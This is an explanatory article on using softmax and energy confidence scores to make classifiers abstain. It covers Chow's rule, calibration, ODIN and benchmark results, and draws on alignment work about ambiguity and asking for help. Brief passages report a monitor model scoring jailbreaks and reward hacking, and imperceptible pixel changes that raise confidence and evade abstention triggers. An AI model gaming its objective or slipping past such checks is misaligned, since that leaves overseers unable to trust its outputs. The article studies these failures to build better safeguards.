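# Softmax and energy confidence scores as abstention triggers, and what they miss

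## What is an abstention trigger, and what is it supposed to catch?

An abstention trigger is a score with a threshold that determines when an automated system declines to act or passes the case to a person. Engineers usually attach one to a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might label a scan "tumour" or "no tumour", or a proposed action "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Without a trigger, a classifier assigns one of its classes to every input, so the tumour classifier would label even a photograph of a sandwich "tumour" or "no tumour".

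Many common triggers use a score computed from the classifier's own outputs. Two of the best known are the largest softmax probability and the energy score, which both require almost no extra computation. Whether they trigger abstention in the right cases depends on what those outputs measure, which depends on how the classifier was trained.

### From logits to probabilities

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cat, dog and fox. For each photograph the network computes one raw number per class, called a logit. Suppose the logits are 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

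- cat: e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰) = 20.09 / 23.80 = 84.4%
- dog: 2.72 / 23.80 = 11.4%
- fox: 1 / 23.80 = 4.2%

The largest of these, 84.4%, is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP.

The network learns to produce its logits by training on labelled examples. The usual measure of error, or loss, is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. If the label on this photograph is "cat", the loss is −ln 0.844, or 0.17. If the label is "dog", the loss is 2.17. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over all the examples.

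When labels vary among similar inputs, training with cross-entropy pushes a network's probabilities toward the frequency of each label. For example, a batch might contain grainy night photographs that look alike to the network, 70% of them labeled "dog" and 30% "fox". If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on all of them, its average loss is 0.76. At 0.7 the loss is 0.61, the minimum. With enough data and enough flexibility, the network's probabilities come to match how often each label goes with each kind of input. The network therefore learns label predictability, which is how surely one can infer, from the input, the label that the training process would assign.

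### When to answer and when to stop

The simplest trigger compares a confidence score with a threshold. The system returns its top class if the score is above the threshold and abstains if it is below. A higher threshold means fewer mistakes among the answers but more cases left for someone else. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes how researchers plot this trade-off as an error-reject curve.

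The standard rule for setting the threshold comes from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c. If the top class has a true probability p of being right, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. Chow's rule is therefore to abstain when 1 − p is greater than c, which is the same as when p is below 1 − c.

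Let c be 0.2, so that one mistake is as bad as five referrals to a person. The threshold is then 0.8. If the 84.4% for the cat photograph is accurate, answering has an expected cost of 0.156 and the system should answer. On the grainy photographs the top class is right 70% of the time. Answering a hundred of them would cost about 30, while referring them all would cost 20, so the system should abstain. (Charoenphakdee and colleagues assume that c is below 0.5. With only two classes the top one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a higher c would never lead to abstention.)

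Chow's rule assumes the true value of p, but a real system has only the network's estimate. If the network reports 0.95 on the grainy photographs, they all pass the threshold and the system still incurs the penalty of 30. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. The estimate need not be exact, though. As Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, the decision depends only on whether p exceeds 0.8, so values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

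Chow's rule has reappeared in work on language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes instructions that tell a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and that it will score 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and lose t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so the expected score from answering, p − 9(1 − p), is positive only when p exceeds 0.9, which is Chow's rule with c = 0.1. In October 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* reported training a single language model to answer or abstain according to whatever confidence target the user writes in the prompt.

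### Three reasons to hold back

Chow's rule treats every doubtful case the same way, as a chance of getting the label wrong. But cases can be doubtful for different reasons, and the person who receives one would need to respond differently depending on the reason.

The input may be unfamiliar, such as a picture of a tractor given to the cat, dog and fox classifier. Such an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it does not come from the same source as the training data; inputs that do are in-distribution. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call abstaining on OOD inputs novelty rejection, and list several sources of them: broken sensors, gradual drift in the world, and deliberate attempts to mislead the classifier. These inputs may not get low confidence. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*,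 Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) warn that models can give misleading confidence values to kinds of input they never saw in training.

Or the label may be hard to predict, as with the grainy night photographs. The network has seen plenty of them, but they don't contain enough detail to tell a dog from a fox. Hendrickx and colleagues call abstaining on such inputs ambiguity rejection. They stress that more training data often will not help, either because the input lacks the feature that would determine the label or because the chosen type of model is too simple to express the true pattern.

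Statisticians have terms that roughly match these two cases. Aleatoric uncertainty, as with the night photographs, would remain even with more data. Epistemic uncertainty, as with the tractor, comes from having too little data. A formula splits a model's total uncertainty between the two.

Human disagreement, by contrast, is the spread of judgements that different people give, or would give, on the same item. Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to screen proposed policies, and one proposal would move people who have never smoked up the waiting list for lung transplants. Half the public finds this fair and half finds it outrageous. A single ethics officer, who always rejects such proposals, supplied all the training labels. The proposal is then familiar and its label is easy to predict, so a well-trained classifier would answer "unacceptable" with high confidence and would be correct according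 to its training labels.

Hendrickx and colleagues' scheme has no place for this third case. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) come closer in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models. They separate three grounds for declining to answer: the question itself, the model's knowledge, and human values. They note that the first and last are hard to express in terms of model confidence. By "human values" they mean requests that could do harm or that ask for the model's personal opinions, which is a broader and looser category than measured disagreement. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a little evidence that language models handle the three grounds differently. It found that the internal patterns controlling abstention on each ground overlapped only partly, though it examined just two small models.

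### Why disagreement matters when a system judges options

In the dog and fox case, there is a fact about which animal was in front of the camera, and abstaining protects the system from getting it wrong. For a contested policy, the training data contains only a label produced by some procedure, such as a majority vote or the ethics officer's ruling. A system could match that label every time, and so make no errors under Chow's rule, while still overriding half the people it affects. If those people ought to have a say, their disagreement is the reason to refer the case, however well the classifier predicts the label.

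An abstention trigger is needed for proposals that no one has judged yet. If a hundred people have already judged a proposal, anyone can count the votes. A system that plans or searches will generate many unjudged proposals, and the trigger has to predict from the description alone how people would divide over them. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) argue in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* that a system should detect likely moral disagreement and take it into account in what it does next, and they built a small test of this ability.

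Search also tends to push a system towards odd cases. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a machine that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples and then makes extremely tiny ones, because they are cheap and still count as screwdrivers. They suggest restricting such a system to a "conservative concept", which could include only unambiguously positive cases. A system that screens proposals this way would act only on what is clearly acceptable, so it would need a working test for ambiguity before it could act.

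### The proposal that systems should ask

That test was already an open problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their operators intend. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) considered a system that learns what people value from labelled examples. The examples might rate happy people highly and suffering people poorly, but include no lifelike dolls that imitate happiness. Soares argued that a safe learner must notice the features on which its data give no guidance and ask its operators about them. Soares also warned that the system might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation before it asked whether the people need brains, and that the programmers might have lost interest by then.

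Taylor and colleagues put this problem, which they call "inductive ambiguity identification", first on their list of eight research topics. They illustrate it with an old machine learning fable in which a network seems to have learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Its training photographs showed every Soviet tank in sunshine and every American one under cloud, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that could detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and query the user about them.

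One approach is "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, in which the learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits its data and answers only when those hypotheses agree. On a bright picture of an American tank, the hypotheses "the user cares about tank type" and "the user cares about brightness" give opposite answers, so the learner asks a person and discards the hypothesis that the person's answer contradicts. Under the right conditions, the learner asks a limited number of questions and makes no serious errors, but those conditions are very restrictive. One of the hypotheses has to be correct, and efficient methods exist only for very simple sets of hypotheses.

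A KWIK learner does not look for human disagreement, either. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a MIRI talk on the same agenda, describes a learner that estimates the probability that a person would label an image "cat". The learner asks a person when its plausible models differ over that probability by more than a set margin, for example if one model puts it at 0.9 and another at 0.2. If all the models put it at 0.5, they agree that people would split evenly, so the learner answers "0.5" without asking.

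A classifier can ask its user about borderline inputs and still learn the wrong concept. *Inductive ambiguity*, an undated LessWrong wiki article, describes the tank classifier showing its user patches of random pixels at medium brightness. The user labels each one "not a tank", and the classifier concludes that tanks are very bright. Its questions refined a concept based on brightness, when it needed to find out which concept the user had in mind.

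*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) later made the idea of asking for help more concrete. It analyses an agent that measures how far its current situation is from anything it has experienced and asks a human mentor when the distance is large. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions, such an agent can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

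A year earlier, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) used the agent's own uncertainty instead. It trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it had to reach was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agent could ask a stronger agent for a move whenever its probabilities over possible moves indicated uncertainty. Asking improved its results, even when it asked very rarely. But it mostly asked after running into the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be. It hardly ever asked when it came across the coin in its new place, which was the actual change.

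### The cheapest candidate, and how to grade it

The main attraction of confidence scores is that, like that agent's move probabilities, they are available without extra work. They need only the logits, which the classifier has already computed, so an engineer can add a threshold to a finished system in an afternoon. Alternatives require more: KWIK learning needs a stock of rival hypotheses, and a distance-based trigger needs a sensible measure of distance. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) also mentions ensembles of several networks and a network that learns to classify and to reject at the same time. But a confidence trigger can be no better than its score, and Taylor and colleagues described neural networks as notoriously overconfident and said that by default they do not identify ambiguities.

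Researchers grade these scores mostly with two numbers. Suppose a classifier gives the following confidence scores to five familiar and five unfamiliar inputs.

| Inputs | Confidence scores |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.92, 0.70, 0.65, 0.50, 0.40 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from the other (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*). Of the 25 possible pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar input, the familiar input scores higher in 21, so the AUROC is 84%. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

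FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% acceptance) is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is low enough to accept 95% of the in-distribution ones. Here the threshold has to drop to 0.60 to accept all five familiar inputs, because accepting four would be only 80%. Three of the five unfamiliar inputs, at 0.92, 0.70 and 0.65, are then accepted as well, so the FPR95 is 60%. The same ten scores give an AUROC of 84%, which looks respectable, but an operator who could not turn away familiar inputs would also accept most of the unfamiliar ones.

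AUROC can be calculated for any two groups, such as right and wrong answers, or proposals that people agree about and proposals that divide them. The result applies only to the two groups compared. If, of the five familiar inputs above, those with scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 were contested proposals and the other two were uncontroversial, an uncontroversial proposal would outscore a contested one in four of the six pairs. The same classifier and scores would then give an AUROC of 67% for spotting disagreement.

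## How does the largest softmax probability serve as a trigger?

By 2016, researchers had plenty of anecdotal evidence against treating softmax probabilities as confidence. That year, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether the largest one, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), could flag both inputs that the classifier gets wrong and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They offered it as a baseline for others to improve on.

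### The original tests

For images, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Their text classifiers sorted film reviews into positive and negative, assigned news items to subjects, and tagged each word of *Wall Street Journal* articles with its part of speech. A speech network recognised the sounds in recorded sentences. The unfamiliar inputs came from other datasets, from artificial noise and from news subjects left out of training. A selection of the results:

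| Classifier | Inputs to catch | AUROC | Mean MSP on those inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | its own errors | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | its own errors | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | its own errors | 87% | 66% |
| Film reviews | its own errors | 82% | 74% |
| MNIST digits | random noise | 90% | 91% |
| MNIST digits | printed characters | 85% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | pictures of scenes | 95% | 72% |
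| Film reviews | product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| Speech sounds | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |
| *Wall Street Journal* words | words from weblogs | 61% | 93% |

The largest softmax probability did better than guessing on every task, usually by a lot. It did worst on the weblogs, whose style is close to a newspaper's.

AUROC doesn't measure how many false alarms a person would have to review. The digit classifier got only 1.7% of its test images wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured precision, the share of flagged answers that were wrong, and it averaged 48% over the range of possible thresholds. The classifier would have read roughly half of the digits sent to a person correctly.

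The speech experiments suggest that the MSP detects noise reliably only when the noise confuses the classifier. Background noise more than doubled the first network's errors, and the MSP separated noisy recordings from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 98% or more. On a second network, noise raised the error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and the AUROC fell to 70% for car noise and 68% for restaurant noise. The noise was still detectable, since an extra module, trained to reconstruct the input and judge whether it looked normal, reached 98% and 95% on the same recordings. Missing this noise is harmless if an operator only wants to avoid wrong answers, but it is a problem if the operator wants to be alerted to any unusual input.

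### Inflated values in a useful order

Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the probability is misleading when read on its own. Their digit classifier gave random noise a mean MSP of 91%, even though none of its predictions could be right, because the noise contained no digits. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Doubling the logits for the cat photograph from 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 2 and 0 would raise the MSP from 84.4% to 98.0%.

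A score can still rank inputs well when all its values are too high, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a classifier's true chances of being right on four photographs are 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45, but it reports 0.99, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.86. The order is the same, so the AUROC is the same. But with the threshold of 0.8 from the earlier example of Chow's rule, the classifier would send none of the photographs to a person when it should send three.

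An engineer can fix this by correcting the probabilities (for example, by dividing the logits by a temperature) or by moving the threshold. A threshold of 0.97 would send the same three photographs to a person. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that a trigger therefore needs only a good ranking. The engineer can use labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on to pick a threshold that, for example, sends 20% of cases to a person or leaves at most 5% errors among the answers.

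Such a threshold is less reliable the more later inputs differ from those examples. Jaeger and colleagues set one this way for another confidence score on CIFAR-100, aiming for an error rate of at most 15%. The error rate stayed within that limit on ordinary test images but exceeded it when they corrupted the images.

A threshold also does not carry over from one network to another. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, published in October 2026, compares three kinds of network that outline tumours in scans. On the scans where they failed completely, two of the networks had mean top probabilities of 0.41 to 0.46. The third, a transformer, averaged about 0.98 while marking the wrong structure. A threshold that catches the first two networks' failures could easily miss the transformer's.

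### Why the score suits mistakes

The MSP is the network's own estimate of p, the probability in Chow's rule. If the estimate is accurate, no cleverer score is needed.

An accurate p also gives the best possible ranking. If a classifier has a 0.9 chance of being right on one photograph and a 0.7 chance on another, the chance that it gets only the first right is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, and the chance that it gets only the second right is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. Ranking the first photograph higher is therefore more likely to put a correct answer above a wrong one, and the same reasoning applies to every pair. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) includes a general proof that no score computed from a classifier's outputs can have a higher AUROC for detecting errors than the true probability of being right given those outputs.

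The proof is about the true probability, which the MSP may estimate poorly. Kalita and Singh's retinal scans show one way this can happen. Drusen, one of the four classes, made up 8% of the training images but a quarter of the test images. The classifier had learned that drusen were rare, and it recognised only 12% of them. The MSP's AUROC for detecting errors was 77.8% on these scans, against 88% to 95% on three collections of photographs, although the scans were also much harder to classify.

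### A comparison across kinds of failure

By 2022 researchers had proposed many replacements for the MSP. Jaeger and colleagues complained that researchers working on misclassification, OOD detection, abstention and uncertainty all claimed to be preventing silent failures, but each group ran its own tests and left out the others' methods. They were particularly critical of OOD research. Suppose a classifier that tells apes from bears is given a kind of ape that was not in its training data, and correctly classifies it as an ape. An OOD test could reward a confidence score for rejecting that prediction. Jaeger and colleagues instead counted a failure whenever the classifier's prediction differed from the recorded label.

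They trained classifiers on six image collections: house numbers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, wildlife photographs, tissue slides and a set of everyday objects and animals. They then tested thirteen scores on several kinds of input:

- new images from the same source as the training data
- unseen varieties of a known class, such as a new breed of animal
- images spoiled by 15 types of corruption at five strengths
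- images of entirely new classes

Besides the MSP, the scores included the largest raw logit and three methods that learn confidence during training: ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor. Another score was a variant of the MSP based on Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 50 times with random parts switched off and averages the probabilities.

Their measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible thresholds. Lower is better. These are some of the results for convolutional networks:

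| Score | Wildlife, same source | CIFAR-100, corrupted images | CIFAR-100, with new classes from Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 6.2% | 28.9% | 32.1% |
| MSP averaged over 50 runs | 5.3% | 26.9% | 31.8% |
| Largest logit | 9.0% | 31.2% | 27.0% |
| ConfidNet | 14.3% | 29.0% | 28.5% |
| DeepGamblers | 10.1% | 31.1% | 29.1% |
| DeVries and Taylor | 9.6% | 32.7% | 33.8% |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures, although scores designed for OOD detection often did better on new classes. For example, a distance-based score for vision transformers was among the best at detecting new classes, but its average error rate on ordinary wildlife photographs was 18.8%, compared with 8.6% for the MSP.

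The MSP was best overall, but not on every collection. On tissue slides from the same source as the training data, DeepGamblers had an average error rate of 0.4%, compared with 1.0% for the MSP. Part of that gap came from a more accurate classifier, since AURC improves both when a classifier makes fewer mistakes and when its mistakes are better detected. The strongest version of the baseline was often the one averaged over 50 runs, which loses much of the MSP's advantage in compute. The study covered only images, mostly used fairly small convolutional networks, and averaged only two training runs on one of the six collections.

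The comparison revealed a rounding problem that anyone using the MSP should check for. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so a value extremely close to 1 is rounded to exactly 1. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, 32-bit numbers rounded 82% of the scores to 1, which left those inputs tied. The AUROC for detecting errors was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers.

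### Later comparisons

Two years later, members of the same group showed that their own measure, AURC, gives too much weight to the few mistakes made with the highest confidence (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). In a ranking of 20 answers, a mistake in first place adds nearly five times as much to the AURC as one in tenth place. Under their replacement measure it adds about twice as much. When they rescored the benchmark, the top three methods changed on five of the six collections. The main conclusion, that no score consistently beat the MSP, still held, though averaging over dropout runs improved the MSP in most settings.

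*Failure detection in medical image classification* tested nine scores on six datasets and also found that none of the advanced methods consistently beat the plain softmax score. Methods that were better at detecting OOD inputs or had better-calibrated probabilities were not necessarily better at catching mistakes. The broadest benchmark, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Perini, 2024), compared 18 abstention methods on 44 image and tabular datasets and found no clear winner. The best choice depended on what the user wanted.

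Kalita and Singh's results from October 2026 broadly support using the MSP to detect everyday mistakes. Over 48 runs with convolutional networks, the MSP detected errors with an AUROC of 87.6%, compared with 80.4% for the largest logit and 78.4% for the energy score. They also tested whether a prediction stays the same after small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. That check took 8 to 15 times as much computation and did worse than the MSP in every family of models. One method, averaging the probabilities over flipped and shifted copies of each image, did beat the MSP on ordinary images, with 93.9% against 92.0% for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Like the dropout variant, this method keeps the softmax score but uses more computation to estimate it better.

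The MSP did much worse when something pushed the network's confidence up. On images full of random noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. Kalita and Singh also steered the classifier towards wrong answers by making pixel changes too small to matter to a person. The MSP's AUROC for telling untouched images from altered ones was 37% for the smallest changes and 2% for the largest. The altered images usually got the higher confidence, so a trigger would have held back untouched images rather than altered ones.

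Outside image benchmarks, all the confidence scores can be weak at identifying errors. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) tested classifiers on software samples that arrived month by month. On one dataset, an analyst who checked the 400 most uncertain samples each month would have found, on average, at most a third of that month's errors, whichever score was used.

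These comparisons suggest that the MSP is a sensible first choice for catching ordinary misclassifications, and that averaging it over several runs is worth trying where the extra computation is acceptable. They do not show that it reliably detects new classes or manipulated inputs.

### What counts as a mistake

In all the error-detection figures above, a mistake means that the classifier's top class differs from the dataset's label. This is usually what an engineer cares about, since a digit labeled 7, for example, is almost always a 7.

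Sometimes the recorded label is only one of several defensible answers. Jaeger and colleagues looked at classifiers' most confident errors, as judged by the labels. Some of the images showed objects from two valid classes, such as a bird in front of a monitor or a vehicle behind a fence. Traub and colleagues also found that the most confident failures on CIFAR-10 were often ambiguous or mislabelled images. These cases count against the confidence score in the benchmark, even where a person might accept the classifier's answer.

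The label can also record the answer to a different question from the one the model was given. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a model, Jev, that looks for misbehaviour by AI systems and attaches a confidence to each judgement. Confidence separated right from wrong judgements fairly well for jailbreaks, where users get a system to ignore its safety rules (AUROC 84.6%), and for reward hacking, where a system games its objective (87.8%). For social bias, the recorded labels did not correspond to the general question Jev was answering. The AUROC was 35.5%, and none of the most confident tenth of Jev's judgements matched the label.

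## What do temperature and input perturbation add?

Without retraining the model, an engineer can adjust the maximum softmax probability (MSP) by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature, T, or by altering the input slightly before scoring it. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. The cat photograph with logits of 3, 1 and 0 has an MSP of 84.4% at a temperature of 1. Its MSP falls to 62.9% at a temperature of 2, 39.1% at 10, and 33.4% at 1,000, which is barely above an even split between the three classes.

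A mild softmax temperature can make a classifier's confidence match its accuracy. A temperature of 1,000 makes the probabilities useless as estimates of how likely the classifier is to be right, but they may separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones better.

### Matching confidence to accuracy

A classifier is calibrated if about 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues sorted predictions into 15 confidence bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across them. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the average gap was 16.5 percentage points, mostly from overconfidence. Their explanation is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its cross-entropy loss by making its predictions more confident.

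To correct this, they chose the temperature that gave the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples the network had not trained on. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which class ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. The gap on CIFAR-100 fell to 1.3 points. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it fell from 6.3 to 2.0 points for one network. A more flexible method, which learned a matrix of weights for the logits, overfitted the CIFAR-100 examples and widened the gap to 25.5 points.

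Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment that never changes a classifier's predictions. They also point out that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the labelled examples, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which pushes every top probability to 100%. Fitting the temperature on too few examples can therefore make overconfidence worse.

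A fitted temperature would fix the earlier case of the grainy night photographs, which passed Chow's threshold because the classifier was overconfident. If the classifier reports 0.95 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox", a temperature of about 3.5 lowers the 0.95 to the accurate 0.70, and the photographs go to a person.

### How ODIN works

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", uses temperature for the other purpose. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, combined a large temperature with a small change to the image:

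1. Run the image through the network, divide the logits by T and find the top probability.
2. Work backwards through the network to find how the logarithm of that probability would respond to a small change in each pixel. These responses form the gradient.
3. Shift every pixel by a small fixed amount, ε, up or down, whichever raises the top probability.
4. Run the altered image through the network and compute the top probability again, at the same T.
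5. Accept the image if this new score is above a threshold, and treat it as out-of-distribution otherwise.

If ODIN accepts the image, the network classifies the original version. The detector costs one backward pass and one extra forward pass per image.

The nudge in step 3 reverses a well-known attack that alters pixels to lower the probability of the correct class. The nudge raises the score of almost any image, so it is useful only if familiar images gain more. For a small ε, the logarithm of the score rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. Suppose two images both score 0.60, and this sum is 200 for the familiar image and 50 for the unfamiliar one. With ε at 0.001, the scores become about 0.73 and 0.63, so a threshold can separate them.

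Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tended to have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones with the same score, but this is not guaranteed to hold beyond the networks and images they tested. A large ε also makes detection worse, probably because the approximation breaks down.

### What a very large temperature measures

Let there be N classes, and let Δᵢ be the gap between the top logit and the logit of class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of the top logit gives

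MSP = 1 / Σ exp(−Δᵢ/T).

When T is much larger than the gaps, exp(−Δᵢ/T) is close to 1 − Δᵢ/T. The sum is then about N − ΣΔᵢ/T, and ΣΔᵢ is N times the difference between the top logit and the mean logit. So

MSP ≈ (1/N) × (1 + (top logit − mean logit)/T).

N and T are the same for every input, so the ranking depends only on the top logit minus the mean logit. Raising the temperature further hardly changes the order, and Liang and colleagues saw little improvement beyond a temperature of about 100. Adding 10 to every logit leaves this difference unchanged, so the ranking does not reflect the overall level of the logits, which the energy score retains.

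For example, suppose a classifier for dogs, cats and trucks gives a familiar dog photograph logits of 4, 3 and 0, because dogs look like cats and nothing like trucks. It gives an unfamiliar object logits of 4, 2 and 2.

| Input | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 1,000 | Top logit minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dog | 72.1% | 33.389% | 1.67 |
| Unfamiliar object | 78.7% | 33.378% | 1.33 |

In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues found that for a dog photograph the "cat" logit was close behind the "dog" logit and the vehicle logits were far below, while for an unfamiliar image the logits below the top one were bunched together. At a temperature of 1, the high "cat" logit pulls the dog photograph's softmax score below the unfamiliar image's, but at 1,000 the dog photograph scores higher.

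A close runner-up is a good reason to doubt the label, however, so a large temperature can discard information an operator needs to catch mistakes. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), raising the temperature to about 15 lowered the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones across ten networks, from 84.1% to 78.9%. Milder temperatures seem to matter little for this purpose. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes small improvements from reordering inputs, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found the effect negligible.

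The approximation also requires the logits to stay small compared with T. Far enough from the training data, a ReLU network's logits can exceed any fixed T, and its confidence then approaches 100%.

### ODIN's results

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images included noise and pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, which they either cropped or shrank to fit. These are some results for one type of network, DenseNet, with the MSP first and ODIN second:

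| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% → 4.3% | 95.3% → 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 67.8% → 17.3% | 83.0% → 97.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 82.2% → 44.3% | 70.4% → 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 95.4% → 0.2% | 81.8% → 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% → 47.2% | 89.0% → 89.8% |
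| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% → 81.1% | 76.6% → 77.8% |

The improvements are large in the first four rows and small in the last two, where both sets of images come from similar sources. An image of a red pepper, from one of the 20 unseen classes, produced logits much like those of an apple, which was one of the training classes. Temperature scaling and input perturbation did little to separate such images.

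Results on the easier tests may also overstate how well ODIN works. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark, excludes the shrunken images used in ODIN's tests because obvious artifacts make them trivial to detect.

### Tuning on the unfamiliar data

The main objection to ODIN is that Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using images from the same unfamiliar datasets they tested on. For each dataset, they set aside 1,000 images, picked the settings with the lowest FPR95 on those, and tested on the rest. An operator who could do this would already have examples of the inputs the trigger is meant to catch.

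Liang and colleagues replied that the settings carry over. When they tuned on cropped scenes and tested on shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, the CIFAR-10 network accepted 14.9% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 7.5% with matched tuning and 40.7% for the MSP. But their tuning and test sets were fairly similar. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) later found that ODIN's performance depended on the dataset used to tune it. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) found that the best ε for a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 worked poorly for one trained on a tenth of it, and that a badly chosen ε could make ODIN perform worse than the plain MSP.

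Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, removed the need for unfamiliar data. They chose the ε that most raised the scores of held-out familiar images. They also replaced the fixed temperature with one that the network learns to set for each input, so each logit becomes a quotient, hᵢ(x)/g(x), with g between 0 and 1.

The idea comes from the rule for conditional probability. An ordinary classifier treats every input as familiar, so its confidence that an image shows a dog is the probability that the image is familiar and shows a dog, divided by the probability that it is familiar. For a strange image these might be 0.09 and 0.10, which gives a misleading confidence of 0.9. Hsu and colleagues hoped that h would learn to behave like the 0.09 and g like the 0.10, and they used the largest h as the score. The training data has no labels for which inputs are unfamiliar, so the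 design only encourages this split and doesn't guarantee it.

The table gives FPR95 for DenseNet. "ODIN, tuned" used unfamiliar data for tuning, and its figures come from an earlier paper that used the same type of network. "ODIN, untuned" fixes T at 1,000 and sets ε using only familiar images.

| Familiar / unfamiliar | MSP | ODIN, tuned | ODIN, untuned | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
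| CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 52.6% | 7.6% | 48.1% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 59.5% | 13.8% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 77.7% | 57.4% | 40.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 / house numbers | 81.1% | 29.4% | 64.7% | 23.0% |

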